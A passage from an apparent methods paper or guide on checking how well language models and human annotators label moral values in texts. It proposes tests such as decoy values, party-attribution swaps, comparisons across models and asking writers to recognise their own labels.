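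*MoVa* (2025) classifies morals and values under four frameworks, including Schwartz's and moral foundations theory, and draws on 13 datasets. To check whether a finding depends on the framework, researchers could ask the same question under two of them, for instance whether one newspaper appeals to order more than another. If a difference appears under both, it is less likely to be a product of either. A difference that appears under only one is harder to interpret, because the other framework may lack the categories to express it. Yeste and Rosso point out, for example, that moral foundations theory has no counterpart to Schwartz's distinction between personal and societal security.

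Researchers could also test the list by adding a decoy, a value that has little to do with the texts, and counting how often the model reports it. Defining a value makes a model more likely to report it. If the decoy is punctuality and the model finds it in a tenth of interviews about immigration, it probably reported some of the other values only because they were on the list.

Besides rewording the definitions in a prompt, researchers can change information that should not affect the label. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) showed that human coders use party names as a shortcut when they judge political statements, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeats their experiment with language models. A researcher could apply this idea to values by having a model label the sentence "we must protect our families" several times, each time attributing it to a different party. If the label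 changes from security to tradition, the model is using what it associates with the party. That could be reasonable in a study of what the party meant, but it would be circular in a study of whether parties differ.

*Value Faces* tests whether different models rank the ten values in the same order for the same person in the same context. It compares all 66 possible pairs of models, which implies 12 models. The choice of model can matter much more for some values than for others. In the dataset built for *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, GPT-4.1-mini confirmed 58% of ValueLlama's power labels but only 19% of its stimulation labels. A finding about stimulation would therefore need checking with other models far more than one about power. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models share some of their errors.

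Researchers can compare two groups of annotators on training texts too, by training the same encoder on each group's labels and running both versions on the full collection. Any difference beyond the normal variation between training runs would show how much of the annotators' perspective passes into the classifier. If researchers also asked the annotators about their own values, others could repeat Epstein and colleagues' regression, which is impossible with datasets that record nothing about the people who labelled them.

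Keeping each rater's labels separate preserves differences in how people interpret a text. One post collected by Epstein and colleagues reports that a solar storm is about to hit the Earth. One rater saw care for others, because the author was considerate enough to share the news. Another thought of the northern lights and how small people are beside nature, and saw humility. Averaging their labels would produce a little of each value, which neither rater reported. With separate labels, later researchers can check whether certain kinds of reader see certain values. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) also tries to predict how individuals interpret the values in a text from how they label its sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. It favors this approach over demographic personas, which have had limited success in capturing individual views.

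If there isn't time to test everything, abstract texts are a good place to start. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), annotators assigned Schwartz's values to the morals of stories from several languages. They tended to agree on explicit morals about cooperation or sacrifice and disagree on abstract ones about truth-seeking or inner conflict, where a reader has to supply more of the meaning.

Researchers can also ask the writers themselves. All the other tests compare one reader with another. *Value Portrait* points out that manual and automated annotation both record what annotators perceive in a text. Writers have a different kind of authority, at least over what they meant, and researchers studying interviews or chat logs can often contact them.

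Researchers could test the labels by first asking writers, in an open question, what mattered to them when they wrote the text. They could then show each writer two sets of labels, one for their own text and one for somebody else's answer to the same question, without saying which is which. Just asking writers whether they agree with their own labels would be too easy a test, because most people will accept a flattering description. Writers who recognised nothing of themselves in the labels would choose their own set about half the time. If that happened, high agreement with annotators would show only that the system had learned how other people read the writers.
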